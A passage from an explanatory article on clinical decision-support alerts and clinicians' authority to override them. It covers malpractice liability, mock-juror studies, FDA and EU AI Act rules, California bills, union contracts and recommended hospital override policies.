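A protocol lets staff start treatment without debating each case, which matters in sepsis or stroke because the delay can harm the patient. It also protects patients from clinicians who are tired, inexperienced or wrong, such as the triage nurses whose frequent overrides made their results worse than the software's.

The software may also have detected something that the bedside nurse hasn't. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives an example in an interview (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). A patient's heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. A nurse who sees one reading may not be alarmed, but a model can combine the trend with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

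Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to assess every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were in danger. If his estimate is right, these alerts are far more accurate than most of the sepsis scores described earlier. Kaiser's programme in northern California, which also required a response to each alert, was associated with lower mortality. So the rule is defensible as long as it only requires staff to look at the patient. The order Hart refused went further by also specifying what he had to do after looking at the patient.

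### Harm after following and harm after overriding

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. The same test applies when the clinician had software's advice, so following that advice isn't a complete defence and overriding it isn't negligence by itself.

Hart could have faced a claim whether he gave the fluids or withheld them. If he had given them and the woman's lungs had filled, her lawyer would have asked why he ignored the catheter. If he had withheld them and she had died of shock, the lawyer would have pointed to the alert, the protocol and the direct instruction. Nurses also answer to a licensing board for their own acts, and a colleague's order may not excuse a harmful act.

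Experiments with mock jurors suggest how people might judge such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story. Software recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the software recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly soften their judgments.

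In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if software had flagged it and the radiologist disagreed, compared with 50% if the software had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Jurors were more lenient when they also learned how often the software was wrong.

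That last result gives clinicians a reason to want their hospital to measure how often its alerts are false. A physician who overrode a sepsis alert could then show a jury that six out of seven such alerts were false. But participants in these experiments read short summaries, without hearing competing experts or seeing an injured patient, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

The override log can also hurt a clinician. If she overrides an interaction alert, selects "will monitor" and never orders the test, the log shows that she knew about the danger and didn't carry out her plan. It is better for both her and the patient if she gives a short, honest reason and then does what she said she would.

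### Who carries the blame

Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for an error. A hospital may benefit from leaving a clinician in charge, since a 2026 study of public blame found that people blamed the hospital less when a physician was substantively involved in the decision. Her involvement may also protect the patient if she has the time and information to disagree, but the hospital may try to claim the same credit when she only clicks through and nobody has checked the advice.

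Developers and hospitals can also try to shift legal responsibility to the clinician by arguing that her failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the injury. For example, a company whose software recommended ten times the right dose might argue that the physician should have caught the error and is therefore solely liable for the injury.

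A California bill, AB 2575, would have banned that argument. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an official analysis of the April version, explains that the ban would have covered anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, which includes hospitals as well as vendors. They would not have been automatically liable, since a patient would still have had to prove her case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026, so defendants in California can still try the argument.

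### How fear of liability changes a decision

If missing a case brings more blame than treating someone needlessly, a physician may follow an alert that she thinks is wrong. Suppose 100 patients have set off a sepsis alert, and after examining them she believes that 10 have sepsis. Count an unneeded course of antibiotics as 1 unit of harm to the patient and 1 unit of blame for her. Count a missed case as 5 units of harm and 20 of blame. (All of these numbers are invented.)

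| | Harm to patients | Blame for the physician |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the alert and treats all 100 | 90 | 90 |
| She overrides the alert and treats none | 50 | 200 |

The patients do better if she overrides, and she does better if she doesn't. In general, treating minimises a cost when the probability of disease is above

cost of a needless treatment ÷ (cost of a needless treatment + cost of a missed case).

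Based on the figures for harm, she should treat when the probability is above 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. If she used the figures for blame instead, she would treat above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Fear of liability therefore changes her decision for patients whose probability is between 5% and 17%. More training in how to read the score won't fix this, because she already reads it correctly.

Clinicians can also override good advice out of fear of liability. If the software recommends an unusual dose that suits a particular patient, a physician may reject it because the usual dose looks easier to defend. The 2021 experiment suggests that rejecting the advice would help her little in front of a jury, but she may not know that. A hospital could help by naming in advance a specialist who can confirm unusual advice.

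### What the US Food and Drug Administration requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which decision-support software it regulates as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the guidance that the FDA (2026) issued on January 29, replaced a version only three weeks old. Under a 2016 law, software falls outside device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

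1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

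For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software and which data it uses. It also recommends that the screen show facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the method is a trade secret.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition. The FDA excludes anything meant for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It adds that automation bias grows when people must act urgently. The guidance contains pairs of examples that show how urgency changes the result:

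| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart attacks and similar events | The same risk within the next 24 hours |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

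Ordinary drug interaction and allergy alerts can stay outside device regulation if clinicians can see the basis for each alert. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within the hour probably can't. Routine pulse and temperature readings don't count as signals under the first condition for exemption, so an alert like the one for the woman recovering from bowel surgery would most likely fail to qualify only because of its urgency.

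When software is regulated as a device, its maker must meet the FDA's requirements for devices. This doesn't make the software illegal or stop clinicians from overriding it. Dividing the work between maker and clinician is sensible, since clinicians often miss wrong advice even when they have time to check it.

The guidance doesn't define "time-critical." *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth without clarifying the term. A prediction for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and a one-year prediction doesn't, but a developer with a seven-day prediction has to guess. The guidance isn't binding and concerns what makers sell, so a nurse can't use it to show that her hospital must let her refuse an order.

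### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a right to override. Developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, stop the system safely, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such software must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

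An override button alone wouldn't satisfy the requirement for "authority". But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't specify how fast a person must be able to intervene or which member of a hospital team should have the final word. A hospital could give the authority to an on-call physician and none to the bedside nurse. Article 14 also doesn't forbid an employer to discipline someone for an override.

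The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices.

### State laws and union contracts

Newsom signed another California bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use AI to inform decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Two law firms' summaries describe its requirements differently. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement, while Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes reasonable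 steps to preserve the provider's *ability* to exercise it.

The difference could matter in practice, because a hospital where physicians accept every recommendation unread may have preserved their ability to disagree without ensuring that they use their judgement. An earlier, stricter version of the bill required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2575* (2026).

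The law also bars facilities from letting AI perform clinical work that requires a licence. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* gives writing prescriptions and ordering tests as examples, and reports that neither the sponsor's office nor the nurses' union could name a tool in current use that the law would forbid. The California Hospital Association was neutral on the law and agreed that clinicians should make the final decision. However, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) had earlier reported that hospital groups opposed the bill.

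AB 1979 protects judgement in principle, but it was the vetoed bill, AB 2575, that contained protection from punishment. AB 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override the software when their professional judgement called for it. The April version would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" an override or on following the software, and would have let workers complain to the state's labour commissioner.

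The word "solely" would have weakened the protection, because an employer can usually name a second reason, such as a raised voice or a late note. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom called the same wording impractical and said the commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Opponents included the hospital association, the state's medical association and Kaiser. In a joint letter about a slightly earlier version, a coalition of physicians, hospitals and other groups warned that the bill would "undermine patient safety systems" and "impair clinical quality oversight".

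That objection has some merit, because a general right to override could make it harder to defend a hard stop on a lethal dose or to retrain a physician who keeps rejecting good advice. But it doesn't justify leaving nurses unprotected when they had reasonable grounds to object, and a narrower bill could exempt hard stops that a hospital has approved in advance.

A third California law, SB 947, may help indirectly from July 1, 2027. Employers cannot discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. The law covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about employees. A program that ranks nurses by their override rates seems to be covered, but a plain list of overrides that a manager reads might not be.

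Some other US states also provide that health professionals keep their independent judgement when they use AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Like California's rule, these rules do not specify what happens to a nurse whose manager thinks her judgement was poor.

Union contracts have so far done more to let nurses discuss new technology than to let them block it. At UC Davis Health in California, the contract let Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, demand a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a chest sensor that sent alerts about vital signs. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses had to respond to the alerts. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

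New York nurses won AI safeguards in a three-year contract after a 41-day strike in early 2026. Within months, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, the union accused Montefiore Medical Center of breaking the contract by using software to replace 12 nurses who handled insurance reviews. The hospital called the union's claims inaccurate. Neither reported dispute centered on a nurse's right to refuse a recommendation at the bedside.

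### What a hospital policy must state

Because the laws leave so much open, a hospital has to write its own rules. Goettl recommends involving a specialist in nursing software, who knows how the record system delivers an alert, and a nurse who works where alerts are received. They should settle four questions before the software goes live.

**Who may override.** The policy should distinguish declining a step from replacing it. It could let any nurse hold a treatment that she thinks will injure the patient, but allow only prescribers to order a different one. Hart could refuse the fluids, but he couldn't have ordered the dopamine. The policy should also list the hard stops that nobody may override alone and explain why. For staffing software, it should name a person in the building on every shift who can change the schedule. A manager can check whether staff know who that is by asking a few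 night nurses whom they would call.

A nurse who holds a treatment should tell the prescriber immediately and record one line about what she saw, such as "dialysis catheter, fluid risk". The software should show that line to whoever handles the patient next. The person responsible for the alert can wait for a weekly summary, since a message about every override would add to alert fatigue.

**How staff settle a disagreement.** Hart's dispute ended quickly because a physician happened to be within earshot. A policy should name the physician who decides and set a time limit, perhaps five minutes for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. If nobody answers in that time, staff should call the rapid response team. Meanwhile, staff should continue undisputed steps, such as taking blood cultures and repeating the vital signs. If the nurse still thinks the final order is unsafe, she should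 be able to record her objection and ask the physician to take over the task.

**How managers may use override records.** A hospital shouldn't discipline anyone for a high override rate, because careful and careless clinicians can both have one. Managers may use a record to start a review of a particular case, but colleagues from the clinician's profession should judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time. The same standard should apply to clinicians who followed bad advice. Otherwise, staff could protect themselves by following the software even when doing so harms patients. Hospitals should discipline staff only for conduct that would be wrong without any software, such as falsifying a reason, hiding an error or repeatedly failing to do promised monitoring.

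These promises bind only the hospital. They can't stop a patient from suing or a licensing board from investigating, so the policy should also state whether the hospital will pay for the legal defence of a clinician who followed it.
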